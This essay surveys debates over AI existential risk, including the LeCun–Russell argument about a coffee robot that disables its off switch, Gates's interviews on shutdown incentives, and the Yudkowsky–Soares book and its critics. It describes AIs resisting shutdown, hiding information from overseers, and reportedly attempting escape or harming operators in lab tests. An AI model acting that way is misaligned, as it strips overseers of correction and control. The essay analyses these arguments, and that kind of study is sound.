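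Ngo had also said he would be less optimistic if nobody could train language models to reason without first training them to perform tasks in complex environments. He did not think this was the case, because GPT-3 could already do some reasoning without such training. The best reasoning models of 2025 did need reinforcement learning, although OpenAI has not said how much of it resembled acting in an environment. By Ngo's test, developments since 2021 probably give slightly less reason for optimism.

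### Cars and governments

Later that September, in their next published conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky about a world in which AI had already made people ten times richer. Yudkowsky did not expect to see one, and said he expected AGI "to kill everyone before self-driving cars are commercialized". On 14 November he added a note saying that he had put this incautiously, and that "would very tentatively guess" might be a better phrase than "expect".

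On one reading, the claim was already wrong, because Waymo had opened a driverless taxi service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. The service has since spread to several other American cities. Yudkowsky presumably meant cars that people everywhere could buy or use, since he expected approval to lag years behind the technology. On that reading, the claim is still open. No outcome could refute the softened version, because it is only a very tentative guess.

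Ngo also asked how governments would respond to AI. Yudkowsky guessed, "They don't." He expected about as much advance preparation as governments had made for the 2007 mortgage crisis, at least until somebody got killed. He was not sure this was more than 50% likely, but thought it more likely than any equally simple alternative. For a single government, such as the American or British one, he put the probability above 50%. He allowed that two governments somewhere might hold a discussion between cabinet officials.

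In *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios (September 2026) reported that, after their presidents met, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks. They also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. This counts against Yudkowsky's claim that the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow was "lost social technology" that governments could no longer create.

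Yudkowsky's more careful forecast is harder to judge, because nobody can measure how effective AI measures are until there is a crisis for them to prevent. He said that a government's response would probably be no greater and no more effective than its preparation for pandemics before 2020. Governments had written many pandemic plans by then, and the plans proved poor only when a pandemic came. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) describes the main American measure of that month, an accord that the companies have no legal obligation to follow. Yudkowsky could reasonably say that this is what he had in mind.

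### Forecasts without a score

Some of the other claims were too vague to test. At the start of their chat, Christiano told Yudkowsky that AI would probably "move slowly through the human range on many tasks", whereas Yudkowsky's view implied a quick passage, but neither said how many years would count as slow. AI went from struggling with school math problems in 2021 to the hardest tier of FrontierMath in 2026. Five years is slow compared with a week, but fast compared with the decades that computer chess needed.

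Yudkowsky often described what would not surprise him, and such statements cannot turn out wrong. He said he would not be surprised by online anime companions with impressively humanlike conversation, since nobody needs a regulator's permission to offer them. This was a good guess. Chinese rules on humanlike AI services took effect in July 2026, according to *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (South China Morning Post, July 2026). But he had introduced the companions as a science-fiction scenario, and he could have said the same, just as confidently, about something that never happened without being wrong.

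He made one claim precise enough to be proved wrong. He did not think anyone could get an AI to make two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, and put them on a plate without the world ending. Nobody has tried, so the claim is still untested.

The growth forecasts are also clear but far from their deadlines. In the comments under the olympiad post, Christiano gave a 25% chance that automation would make the economy grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. Yudkowsky could not collect on a bet after the end of the world, so Christiano proposed letting him win early, for example if growth jumped from below 10% one year to 50% the next. Yudkowsky had named some events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including average programmers earning $10 million a year and a single AI costing $10 trillion to train. Christiano replied that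 he did not expect many such programmers either, and that he expected training runs of that size only after people had faced the danger from AI.

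## Skeptics from outside the AI safety community (2019 and 2022)

Ngo, Christiano and Shah all worked on AI safety and agreed with Yudkowsky that advanced AI could be very dangerous. Most AI researchers work on something else, and some of them have also expressed doubts, in a public argument among well-known scientists in 2019 and in interviews with 97 researchers in 2022.

### The coffee robot

In 2019 Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, shared an article he had written with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador for *Scientific American*. They argued that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The comments turned into a long debate, which Ben Pace copied from Facebook and posted as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019).

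Elliot Olds, a commenter, objected that the people who worry about AI don't think it needs such a drive. Power and survival are useful for almost any goal, so an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this idea instrumental convergence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said a toy mathematical model was enough to prove the point. In the model, a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee, a human may switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

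Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human would switch the robot off with probability *p*. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. It will therefore press the button whenever *p* is above zero, although nobody gave it hatred or an instinct for survival.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, asked LeCun for his response. Russell had once told a magazine that people had explained the point to LeCun "in very simple terms". LeCun now restated the argument correctly and said that he understood it, but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world where people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would give it idiotic goals and no safeguards. Russell had made the same kind of mistake about LeCun that Yudkowsky later made about Ngo. LeCun gave five reasons for not worrying:

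1. The robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee.
2. Nobody would be stupid enough to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.
3. People could add to the machine's objective if it behaved badly, much as education and laws shape human behavior.
4. Any machine is open to physical attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person but can still kill one.
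5. A second machine built only to stop the first would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones.

The second reason is easy to check in Russell's model. If designers subtract a penalty *c* for pressing the button, the robot expects 1 − *c* from pressing it, so it leaves the button alone as long as *c* is larger than *p*. Zador objected that killing people is risky because they might retaliate. If retaliation would stop the robot with probability *q*, the robot expects 1 − *q* from pressing the button, so it presses only if *q* is smaller than *p*. Both men were right that Russell's result depends on his assumptions.

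But the robot may have other ways to stay on. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch. It would then get its full reward without any penalty. Russell pointed out that a machine nobody can switch off was one of the things he wanted to avoid. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there are too many such exceptions to write each into an objective. LeCun's safeguards work for the dangers the designers have thought of, and the two sides disagreed about how many the designers would miss.

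### Brakes and Facebook

LeCun compared the worry to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, and asked why anyone would leave out the brakes. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher, agreed that aligning AI with human values was still unsolved, but she also asked why people would build machines that don't share those values. Russell answered that people build such machines all the time, because the standard approach to AI gives a machine a fixed objective and assumes the objective is right.

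LeCun then cited his own employer, Facebook, as evidence that people correct such mistakes. He said it had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his point, because LeCun had said that only very stupid people would put the wrong objective into a super-powerful machine, and Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reaches billions of people. LeCun found this unremarkable because he thought people always discover bad side effects and then fix them.

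I think Russell won this exchange, though not the larger argument. The example shows that competent people choose bad objectives, a mistake LeCun had called unbelievably stupid. It also shows that they can change those objectives afterwards, which was LeCun's more important claim. Near the end, he suggested everyone might agree that nobody can predict all the consequences of an objective and that people must be able to update it. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building something powerful whose objective nobody could modify.

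Bengio had already questioned whether people would keep the ability to modify it, since a machine cleverer than its makers might foil their attempts. LeCun answered that people could build an equally powerful AI to set the objectives. He compared this AI to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network, the generator, produces outputs such as images and the discriminator judges whether they look real. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against a judge that never changes ends up producing only one kind of output. He concluded that much more research was needed. The transcript has no reply from LeCun on this point.

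Russell also left an objection from LeCun unanswered in the transcript. Russell had said that his argument covered nearly all AI systems of the time, because they optimize a fixed objective. LeCun objected that developers train these systems in advance and that the finished system then does its task without consulting the objective. He thought it therefore had no way to depart from its original behavior by itself.

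Alfonso and Yudkowsky's Simplicios never raise this objection. It weakens Russell's version of the argument much more than Yudkowsky's, since Yudkowsky worries that a system that no longer consults its training objective may be pursuing something else. LeCun's conclusion that such a system cannot misbehave on its own also now looks wrong, given the unrequested simulated attacks in the British tests of GPT-6 Astra.

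LeCun's idea of correcting objectives as problems appear is close to Alfonso's plan of letting pilots steer the rocket back on course. Unlike Alfonso, LeCun explained how it would work. He wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that the people in charge of a machine could teach it to behave without rewriting its code. He also offered a precedent, which Russell could use against him.

Bengio, who was not firmly on either side, summarized both positions, a role that a writer inventing the debate would have had to give to a character. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not willing to take the remaining risk. Zador agreed with much of the summary. LeCun did not dispute the 99.9% figure, but he corrected the description of his defensive machines, which he saw as police for AIs rather than soldiers.

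### Ninety-seven interviews

LeCun is famous partly for his opinions about AI risk, so he may not be typical. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, asked less prominent researchers about the same argument. According to the project's page *Interviews*, Gates picked 92 people at random from submissions to NeurIPS 2021 and ICML 2021, two major machine learning conferences, and found five more through recommendations. The invitations described a study of how researchers see AI and its future, and Gates wrote that they did not mention AI safety.

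Gates described the main group of interviews in a 2022 talk at Stanford. They took place over Zoom between 2 February and 4 March 2022, lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and usually included some debate. Gates first published 11 of them in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022). After asking the other participants for permission, Gates released 83 in all, along with a guide to the arguments, as announced in *“AI Risk Discussions” website*.

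Gates asked each researcher when, if ever, people would build AI able to do a job such as running a company. Gates then asked what they thought of two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second, the coffee robot argument, was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Gates illustrated the second with an AI chief executive that needs human approval for its plans and therefore leaves awkward information out of a one-page memo.

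Gates and Maheen Shermohammed later counted the responses:

| Claim | People who responded | People who accepted it at some point |
|---|---|---|
| People will eventually build such AI | 96 | 73 |
| Its goals will not be quite what its designers intended, which is dangerous | 95 | 55 |
| It will have an incentive to avoid being shut off, which is dangerous | 91 | 55 |

A majority accepted each claim, but fewer accepted the whole argument. Among the 68 academics who responded to both of the arguments about danger, 44% accepted both. The table also overstates agreement, because it counts anyone who ever agreed, including people who disagreed at another point in the same conversation. At least 18 people took both sides on whether the AI's goals would match its designers' intentions. Of the 30 people who said at some point that AGI would never come, nine eventually estimated when it might.

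### What the doubters said

People who thought AGI would never come most often said they couldn't see it following from current progress. Others believed it would first need a body, a kind of creativity machines cannot have, or a full understanding of the human brain.

A common objection to the claim about designers' intentions was that researchers would solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI. Some said that companies would test their systems before releasing them, or that nobody would design an objective so badly. Others said that perfect alignment is unnecessary, or that humans have alignment problems too. Gates replied to the last point that an advanced AI would have much more power than most people do, and that its values could be far stranger than those of people, who share a biology and much of their culture.

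Interviewees who rejected the claim about shutdown most often said that developers would not design an AI's objective that way, or that humans or other AIs would watch over it. LeCun had given both reasons in 2019. Some interviewees also shared his view that people could physically stop a dangerous machine. His opinions were therefore a fairly good guide to those of researchers little known outside their field.

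Seventeen people thought misuse of AI was a bigger problem than an AI with the wrong goals, and 11 thought other large threats to humanity were worse. Seven said they would need to know what kind of AGI people would build before they could work on making it safe. Gates was somewhat sympathetic to a similar objection, that it is hard to predict how future systems will fail until those systems are closer. In the 1950s, someone worried about AI could hardly have made progress on its safety without knowing about deep learning.

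### Whether invented skeptics are straw men

The interviews let us check the complaints that readers of *The Rocket Alignment Problem* made about Alfonso, by comparing him with real researchers:

| Researchers' objection | How common | Alfonso's nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| AGI will never come | 30 people at some point | Doubts that planes will climb as high as balloons |
| Misuse is a bigger problem | 17 people | Asks whether Beth fears ill-intentioned people |
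| Other threats are worse | 11 people | None |
| Nobody would design the objective that way | Among the most common on shutdown | None |
| Humans or other AIs will watch over it | Among the most common on shutdown | Pilots will steer |
| Companies will test it first | Common on designers' intentions | None |
| Humans are misaligned too | Common on designers' intentions | None |
| Perfect alignment is unnecessary | Common on designers' intentions | No real rocket follows a perfect curve |

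Alfonso's objections are no simpler than many of the real ones. Some researchers suggested, for example, that people could just avoid telling an AI that it can be shut down. Gates answered that an AI able to deal with the real world would find this out. If an invented skeptic had made that suggestion, readers would probably have called the character a straw man.

But Yudkowsky also leaves out several common objections, including the one about testing that had already appeared in the LessWrong parody. He has answered that objection elsewhere, so the omission doesn't hide a weakness in his case, but it suggests that an author who wants to answer AI researchers' doubts should first ask a few of them what those doubts are.

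Whether the charge is fair also depends on whom the invented skeptic is meant to represent. The Simplicio who spoke for Christiano's essay poorly represented Christiano, who had spent years on the question. Gates's interviewees mostly gave first reactions, since few had thought much about AI fifty years ahead and only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates found that the five recommended researchers, who had thought about alignment unusually much, generally made more careful arguments than the larger group.

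Expertise in AI did not seem to make people more skeptical, either. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates reported that those who rejected the arguments had a lower average h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has written. People at higher-ranked universities were also more likely to accept both arguments about danger, but this correlation was modest (0.37 among 67 people), and Gates looked at many correlations without adjusting for those that arise by chance.

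Some people who have thought carefully about AI risk also believe that researchers will solve the problem as they go. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah summarized four conversations with researchers who expected AI safety to be solved "by default", and he was one of the four. They found the traditional arguments for AI risk unconvincing and abrupt jumps in AI's abilities unlikely. So an interviewee's brief remark that things will work out may be a guess or the conclusion of a long argument, and a tag in a spreadsheet doesn't distinguish the two.

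### How far to trust the counts

Very few of the people Gates emailed replied, which Gates thought biased the sample toward friendly people. All the interviewees received payment. About 90% were men, more than half worked in the United States, and doctoral students were the largest group. Busy senior researchers who think the subject is nonsense were probably the least likely to agree to an hour-long interview.

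Gates also said in the talk that AGI would likely arrive in our lifetimes and that too few people were working on the problem. Participants heard both arguments from a friendly interviewer who believed them and answered objections on the spot, so some may have agreed out of politeness. Gates asked some participants whether they had changed their minds about anything, but tended not to ask those who seemed unlikely to have done so. Of the 58 with a recorded answer, 24 said yes. Five or six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the participants, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new in their work.

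The categories are also rough. One person labeled most of the responses, knowing who had given them, and Gates did not systematically check the labels. The difference between 17 people and 11 may therefore mean little. The recurring objections are more reliable, particularly those that LeCun had raised independently.

The interviewees were also judging the AI of early 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine during the interviews, which may have made other dangers seem more pressing. New systems such as PaLM and Gato appeared within weeks of the last interview. Gates said in June 2022 that no AI of the time had incentives to avoid being shut down. A researcher who thought then that the argument was speculative had an accurate view of the evidence.

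### What has changed since

More recent surveys suggest many researchers are worried but still don't know the argument. According to a video script by The Right Questions (2026), only 21% of 111 AI experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but 78% said researchers should be concerned about catastrophic outcomes. The 21% probably understates how many have come across the idea, since respondents may recognize it without knowing its name, as some of Gates's interviewees surely did.

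In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This view is similar to the most common reason Gates's interviewees gave for expecting no AGI at all, but it is narrower, since someone can hold it and still expect AGI from a different method.

Bengio has moved further than LeCun. In the 2019 thread he hoped machines could learn moral objectives, and he said such powerful machines were not coming tomorrow. He now works on what he calls "scientist AI". Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence*, a summary of a Davos panel, describes it as training AI to make honest predictions, as scientific laws do, instead of imitating people. He also told the panel he was worried about the safety of current systems.

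A personal blog, *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), discusses a dispute between Bengio and LeCun in February 2026. At a summit in Delhi, Bengio said that AI should make predictions without having any goals, because goals could give it dangerous drives and desires. LeCun took the other side, as he had in 2019, when he wanted machines to have objectives that people could correct.

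## Parables and live questioners around a 2025 book

More than half of the AI researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 had never heard of AI alignment. Three years later, Yudkowsky and Soares took their case to the general public in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Little, Brown published it on 16 September 2025, and it reached the *New York Times* bestseller list within three weeks, according to Kris Yotam's wiki.

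"It" is superintelligence, an AI smarter than any person. Soares gave a short version of the argument in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), a podcast conversation from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. The argument, much the same as Yudkowsky's in 2021, is that an AI ends up with goals that nobody intended, and pursuing them brings it into conflict with people. Soares compared this to building a skyscraper, where the builders don't hate the ants on the site, but the ants lose their home.

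The book is deliberately blunt about this. Alexander explained in his review for Astral Codex Ten that MIRI believes the public is tired of hedged language and might act if somebody made the case plainly.

### The stones in the nest

Many of the book's chapters open with a parable. According to the introduction, these stories are meant to convey some points more simply. One is about intelligent, birdlike aliens who evolved to care how many stones lie in a nest, so that some numbers feel right to them and others feel wrong. Two of the birds discuss whether intelligent creatures on other planets would care about this too. One finds it hard to believe that a clever species could be indifferent, while the other thinks most would be. Readers, who have never worried about the number of stones in a nest, can see that the second bird is right, and can then ask why an AI should care about human happiness.

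The doubting bird's only argument is that correct nests matter so obviously that no intelligent mind could miss it. Some people do expect good values to come with intelligence. But people who build AI more often argue that an AI is not like an alien, because they train it on human writing and then correct its behavior. The bird cannot make this argument, because the birds had no part in making the other species.

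The book's online supplement, which has pages for each chapter, answers many other objections. It puts a reader's question in a heading and the reply underneath. This format avoids portraying the skeptic as a foolish character, but the supplement includes no follow-up questions to the replies.

### Klurl and Trapaucius

Soon after the book appeared, Yudkowsky posted a dialogue of about 23,000 words, which he said readers should treat as nonfiction with a fictional frame. Its characters Klurl and Trapaucius are machines whose names play on those of two robot inventors in Stanislaw Lem's *The Cyberiad*. Trapaucius started life on Earth by releasing a single self-copying chemical. When he returned 20,000 years ago, he found people making handaxes and bows, and thought them amusing. Klurl is alarmed and wants to go back at once in case these "fleshlings" have nuclear weapons by now.

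On the way, Trapaucius argues that this is impossible because people are too weak to spin a centrifuge by hand and die before they can learn everything that goes into a bomb. One person failed to multiply 64-bit numbers after a lifetime of practice. People also took a million years to get from fire to the bow, and Trapaucius thinks forecasters should "draw straight lines" from their data. Klurl replies that Trapaucius gives up at every obstacle, whereas a mind would look for a way around it. People could divide the work, for example, without any of them understanding all of it. Trapaucius then reveals that human brains run ten million times slower than the pair's own. Klurl calculates that 20,000 years still leaves time for 60 trillion consecutive steps of thought, at about a hundred a second, and thinks that could be enough.

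They argue much longer about what people want. Trapaucius plans to announce himself as their creator and tell them to change their preferences so that they want to give him their precious metals. He expects them to obey because machines have "korrigibility", which makes them accept correction from their makers, and he thinks natural selection must have given people something similar, since children who ignored their parents walked off cliffs. Klurl says that other instincts, such as "love", "imitation" and "respect", could also make children listen to their parents some of the time. He doubts that any of these would extend to a machine demanding iridium.

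Trapaucius answers that obedience with occasional errors is the simplest theory. Klurl says it is simple only in the language of machines, who have a short word for korrigibility and many kilobytes of code to carry it out. He then explains how strong the pressure toward korrigibility would have to be. If natural selection favors korrigibility by a factor of *f* over each of *n* rival ways to make children listen, the chance of korrigibility is *f*/(*f* + *n*). Korrigibility has about a 1% chance if *f* is 10 and *n* is 1,000, and is almost certain if *f* is a trillion and *n* is 10. Trapaucius keeps naming pressures that favor obedience, and Klurl keeps asking whether they are strong enough.

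Trapaucius does make the good point that people might have something close enough to korrigibility to serve his purposes. Shah had made a similar point about AI in 2021. Klurl answers that a program that picks each letter by how often letters follow one another in Shakespeare would not produce even a story with the plot of one of his plays before the universe ended. That is true, but a modern language model trained on much more text can write a play with that plot on request. The comparison shows that weak pressure misses a small target, but it does not show how strong the pressure from AI training is.

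Trapaucius then gets sillier. He says human culture must favor korrigibility, admits he has no argument for this yet, and expects to think of one. Readers who share his hopes no longer have anyone making a serious case for them.

When the machines arrive, they find thousands of nuclear missiles and religions that tell people to obey their creator. Trapaucius takes the religions as proof that he was right. He and Klurl kidnap a woman named Karissa Sivar to ask her how to make humanity obey. They first order her to answer some sums correctly and others incorrectly, to learn how her body reacts when she lies. She realizes this and tenses her muscles and raises her voice whenever they tell her to lie. Later she advises them to leave all their data behind and come back when people have had time to check it, which Trapaucius finds surprisingly sensible.

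People use the data to build a superintelligence, and a device that neither machine knew about destroys the surface of the Earth to prevent it. Trapaucius is annoyed, partly because he can no longer win the argument.

### Readers on the form

In the comments, Yudkowsky said the dialogue was for effective altruists who, he thought, had still not grasped that training leaves an AI's motives undetermined. He did not expect to persuade the main proponents of the opposite view, but hoped to reach people who had listened to them.

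One reader doubted that many people were left who could be convinced by a dialogue as long as something by Ayn Rand, and another stopped paying attention during the argument about korrigibility. A third called Klurl's distinction between some pressure and enough pressure the best wording of the disagreement they had seen. This reader wanted someone to estimate the strength of the pressure from real evidence, because people such as the journalist Ezra Klein simply thought it looked strong enough. A sympathetic reviewer, who would have added "probably" to the book's title, considered the book the best long explanation of the danger and the final form of Yudkowsky's explanations for newcomers.

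The most detailed complaint was that Klurl is right by luck. The critic wrote a parody in which a character worries that a random number generator will produce 8,888,888,888, and his companion gives increasingly silly reasons why it won't. The number comes up, and the worrier takes this as proof that the reasons were silly. In the critic's view, Klurl likewise gives no good reason to single out toolmaking over beaver dams or spider webs, and he looks wise only because of the planet the author chose.

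A defender replied that Klurl mostly says Trapaucius should not rule things out, and that nuclear weapons and love are useful examples because readers already know they exist. Readers could have objected that invented examples might be impossible. The defender is right that one neglected possibility is enough to show that Trapaucius is overconfident. But Klurl also insists on expensive shields, and to justify them he needs the danger to be reasonably likely, not just possible. The story ends with nuclear missiles on only one planet, so it can't show how likely they were.

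Another commenter thought that Trapaucius was defending the wrong position. People who consider today's AI obedient claim that Anthropic's training taught its model Claude to follow instructions, that Claude had already absorbed this idea from human writing, and that the behavior carries over to new situations well enough. They don't claim that obedience is natural to every mind. The commenter allowed that their view might be delusional but did not think the dialogue explained why. The commenter also thought Trapaucius could have defended "well enough" better. When Trapaucius compares his theory to the law of gravity, Klurl answers that planets obey that law exactly. The commenter pointed out that Newton's law is only approximately true, yet people used it to get to the Moon.

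Trapaucius also did much less to shape people than AI companies do to shape their systems, since he left a chemical in an ocean and came back billions of years later. One reader expected developers to put many orders of magnitude more effort into alignment than he had. Someone else replied that people had hardly prepared for the next pandemic after the last one, and that companies spend vastly more on making AI capable than on aligning it.

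But Trapaucius resembles a real opponent. In spring 2026 Yudkowsky debated an anonymous man who ran an AI laboratory and had paid $10,000 to do so. According to an AI-written summary of the transcript, the man argued that nobody can predict the future, so Yudkowsky had no right to make confident predictions. Trapaucius uses the same argument to dismiss Klurl's fears. Yudkowsky answered that people who have no idea which lottery number will win can still be confident that theirs won't.

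*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), co-written by the Matthew Barnett who tested Platt's rule in 2021, argues that the book should be full of evidence, given its title, but is not. Adam Becker made a similar criticism in *The Atlantic* and called the book condescending. Trapaucius also accuses Klurl of retreating to unfalsifiable claims. Klurl replies that they have to decide about the shields before they can gather more evidence. That is a reason to take precautions under uncertainty, but it doesn't justify a confident prediction that everyone will die.

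### Objections from 2021

Trapaucius repeats several things that real opponents had told Yudkowsky. When the machines pick up radio signals from Earth, Klurl claims a point from their first argument, and Trapaucius objects that Klurl never made an exact prediction. This is close to what Christiano said about AlphaGo. Klurl admits it, but says that "I don't know" can be a better forecast than ruling something out. This answer works against Trapaucius, whose confident forecast was wrong, but it would not have worked against Christiano, who had given probabilities and offered bets.

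The plan to ask Karissa for help resembles Ngo's suggestion of having AI work on alignment. Yudkowsky had objected that such an AI would need to understand human psychology, and in the story Karissa deceives the machines by guessing how they think. But Trapaucius deliberately picks one of the cleverest people on the planet, while Ngo and Shah hoped to use systems too limited to plan such a deception. No character proposes using a helper that limited.

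The story leaves out two other objections. No character suggests that people might become superb at mathematics without acquiring aims of their own, as Ngo thought AI could. Trapaucius also doesn't argue, as Christiano did, that weaker and less dangerous versions of a technology come first and give everybody time to react. The plot makes this second objection hard to raise, because the machines visit Earth 20,000 years apart and miss everything in between, so even very gradual progress would look sudden to them.

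Yudkowsky may have taken subjects for his invented skeptic from the recorded debates, but the skeptic does not ask the follow-up questions that had caused Yudkowsky trouble.

### Bateman on second chances

Jon Bateman, who hosts the Carnegie podcast, asked about the period that the machines miss. He pointed out that when humans rose to power, no cleverer species was watching them, possibly reading their minds, and able to switch them off. An AI would have to rise while people who were already in charge watched it. Soares agreed that this "definitely gives you more of a chance", but he did not think the chance was large, because people get only one try that counts.

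Bateman objected that people would be watching for warning signs as AI improved and could stop or change it at any point, which sounds like many tries. Soares said that people can learn plenty from weak AIs. In laboratory tests, AIs have already tried to escape, or have tried to kill their operators when researchers fooled them into thinking they could. He conceded that the AIs may have been playing a role. But he argued that a method tested only on an AI too weak to get away has not been tested where failure would be fatal. *The Rocket Alignment Problem* lacked this argument about first tries.

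Bateman then asked why people could not recover after an AI escaped. He compared it to a cartel or a terrorist group, which the authorities can watch and attack. Soares conceded that people might recover from some early losses of control, but this did not reassure him. He said that past some level of ability an AI could win quickly, perhaps by designing its own biological material, and that people handle dangers less competently than they expect to. Ten years earlier, skeptics had told MIRI that an AI would only ever talk to trained gatekeepers and would never be allowed on the internet, but companies connected their AIs to it as soon as they could.

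None of the invented doubters above asks about recovery. Soares's concession doesn't undermine the book's claim, because he was talking about systems weaker than the superintelligence the book is about. But it does mean a lot depends on how far apart the first escape and the point of no return are. Soares had already told Bateman that nobody knows where such a threshold is for AI, "if there even is that line". He used the gap between chimpanzees and humans, Yudkowsky's favorite example in 2021, only to show that thresholds sometimes exist, so people could be close to one without knowing it. That argument is easier to defend than the book's title, and it is a good reason to be careful.

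His example of the gatekeepers is strong evidence that people will take risks they once promised to avoid, but weaker evidence of how they would respond once something had visibly gone wrong.

### Rutt on opacity

Jim Rutt had been arguing with Yudkowsky since 2009, once on the floor of MIRI's group house with Hanson present. He chairs the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, which hopes to make a computer conscious, and he had signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In *Nate Soares on Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (October 2025), Rutt asked Soares whether the book exaggerated how little anyone understands the inside of an AI, given that researchers had begun to find, for example, the parts of a network that correspond to manipulation.

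Soares mentioned a well-known success in which Anthropic's researchers found the pattern inside Claude that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. When they turned it up, Claude brought the bridge into every conversation. But he thought researchers had gone from understanding something like one part in a hundred of a model to two parts in a thousand. On those figures, they understand twice as much as before but a smaller share, because the models have grown faster. He said nobody could yet explain why Sydney, an early Microsoft chatbot perhaps a hundred times smaller than current models, had told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and tried to break up his marriage.

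Ngo and Christiano had wanted Yudkowsky to name tests in advance. Rutt similarly suggested that MIRI define a "Soares threshold", a level of understanding that would reduce its concern at least a little, and thought that explaining Sydney might be the test. He then said "Let's move on" and changed the subject, so Soares never had to say whether he would accept the test. Real questioners can also drop a good question, much as Alfonso did with the fins.

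Rutt next argued that humans are black boxes too, and have believed in crusades and fascism. Soares agreed that people are often bad at pursuing good things but said they do sometimes pursue them. He argued that goodness is a narrow target, and that a mind that never aims at it won't come close. Klurl says much the same about korrigibility, but Soares had to defend the point to Rutt, who had a low opinion of people.

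Rutt also suggested that an AI that resists being switched off may only be repeating what people have written for thousands of years, without wanting anything. Soares thought this was wrong about current systems. He added that if it were right, companies would keep changing their systems until they did more than repeat people, because that would make them more useful. His second answer doesn't depend on how today's AIs work, so it is hard to refute with evidence about them. They then discussed AlphaFold and the dangers of automating alignment research, both of which Ngo had raised in 2021.

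Rutt's remaining disagreement was with the book's proposal for a treaty banning the race to superintelligence, which he tentatively considered a mistake. He and Soares compared the treaty with limits on enriching uranium. Yascha Mounk, a political scientist who also interviewed Soares, later said that Soares had seemed too pessimistic about the technology and too optimistic about governments' ability to stop it. Klurl and Trapaucius hardly discuss what to do, because Klurl offers to pay for the shields himself.

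## Who changed their minds after real debates

In the published record of the 2021 conversations, several participants said they had changed their minds, usually about what the other person believed and only occasionally about AI, but no participant said the other side was right.

### What the participants said

Ngo opened his second debate with Yudkowsky by praising Christiano's arguments that AI will make substantial progress before it can improve itself explosively, and asked how far they had shifted Yudkowsky's views. In their published log, Yudkowsky replied that he didn't remember Christiano shifting him at all. He said that AlphaZero and the rest of the deep learning revolution had shifted him a lot, and asked what Christiano's case added to that. Christiano's essay came out within months of AlphaZero, so AlphaZero may have changed Yudkowsky's mind before he encountered the essay.

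Yudkowsky said one debate had influenced him, his 2008 debate with Hanson, and he thought its audience had made his forecasts worse.

After the September sessions, Yudkowsky kept weighing the two views against events. On 19 October he posted a link that struck him as "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer", according to the log of his discussion with Christiano. On 3 November he thought new evidence favored his own view. A new program, EfficientZero, had reportedly learned Atari games from about two hours of play. He wrote that this, if true, falsified Christiano's view as applied to modern AI, because DeepMind had put substantial effort into its own project in that area. To his credit, he posted the unfavorable item unprompted. Still, he gave the evidence against his view much less weight than the evidence for it, as most people tend to do.

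Christiano's main update in September was learning that Yudkowsky did not expect a newcomer to earn a lot of money from AI. This ruled out a bet but gave Christiano no reason to change his own forecast. In MIRI's closing discussion in March 2022, a participant who was evidently Christiano wrote that he had joined the conversations because he felt Yudkowsky was overselling his way of thinking about the future. He was still somewhat skeptical of it.

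In the same discussion, a reader asked what the conversations had been for, given that nearly everyone involved seemed to accept at least a 5% chance that scaling up AI would kill us all. Shah, judging by a reply that names him, answered that changing this estimate had not been one of his goals. He wanted new models of how AI works. Gaining one that convinced him would probably be worth more than the rest of his work in a year, and adopting Yudkowsky's would change his research completely, because it implies that the research is useless. He hadn't particularly expected that to happen, and elsewhere in the thread he said that his own model tracked reality better. He called himself "quite bad" at noticing when his views changed and could not point to an example, but he was confident that he could now state Yudkowsky's view much better than before.

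Self-reports like these are weak evidence, even from people who try to be honest. One commenter said an acquaintance kept accusing him of arguing from a particular bias. He dismissed the charge because he could find good reasons for his view. He later decided they had both been right, since his thinking that time had been perhaps 65% sound argument and 15% that bias. A debater who looks only for good reasons for his view will find them whether or not the other person influenced him.

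### Ngo six months later

Ngo gave the fullest account. Filan asked him in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a March 2022 podcast interview, whether the conversation had changed his mind, and Ngo named two things.

When Ngo tried to explain his views on governance to Yudkowsky, he realized that they lacked a great deal of detail, and that any optimism he had would need much more specific plans behind it. As a result, he was working on a research agenda for AI governance, the most concrete consequence that any participant reported. Yudkowsky's counterarguments may have helped, but Ngo described the change mainly as fleshing out his own views.

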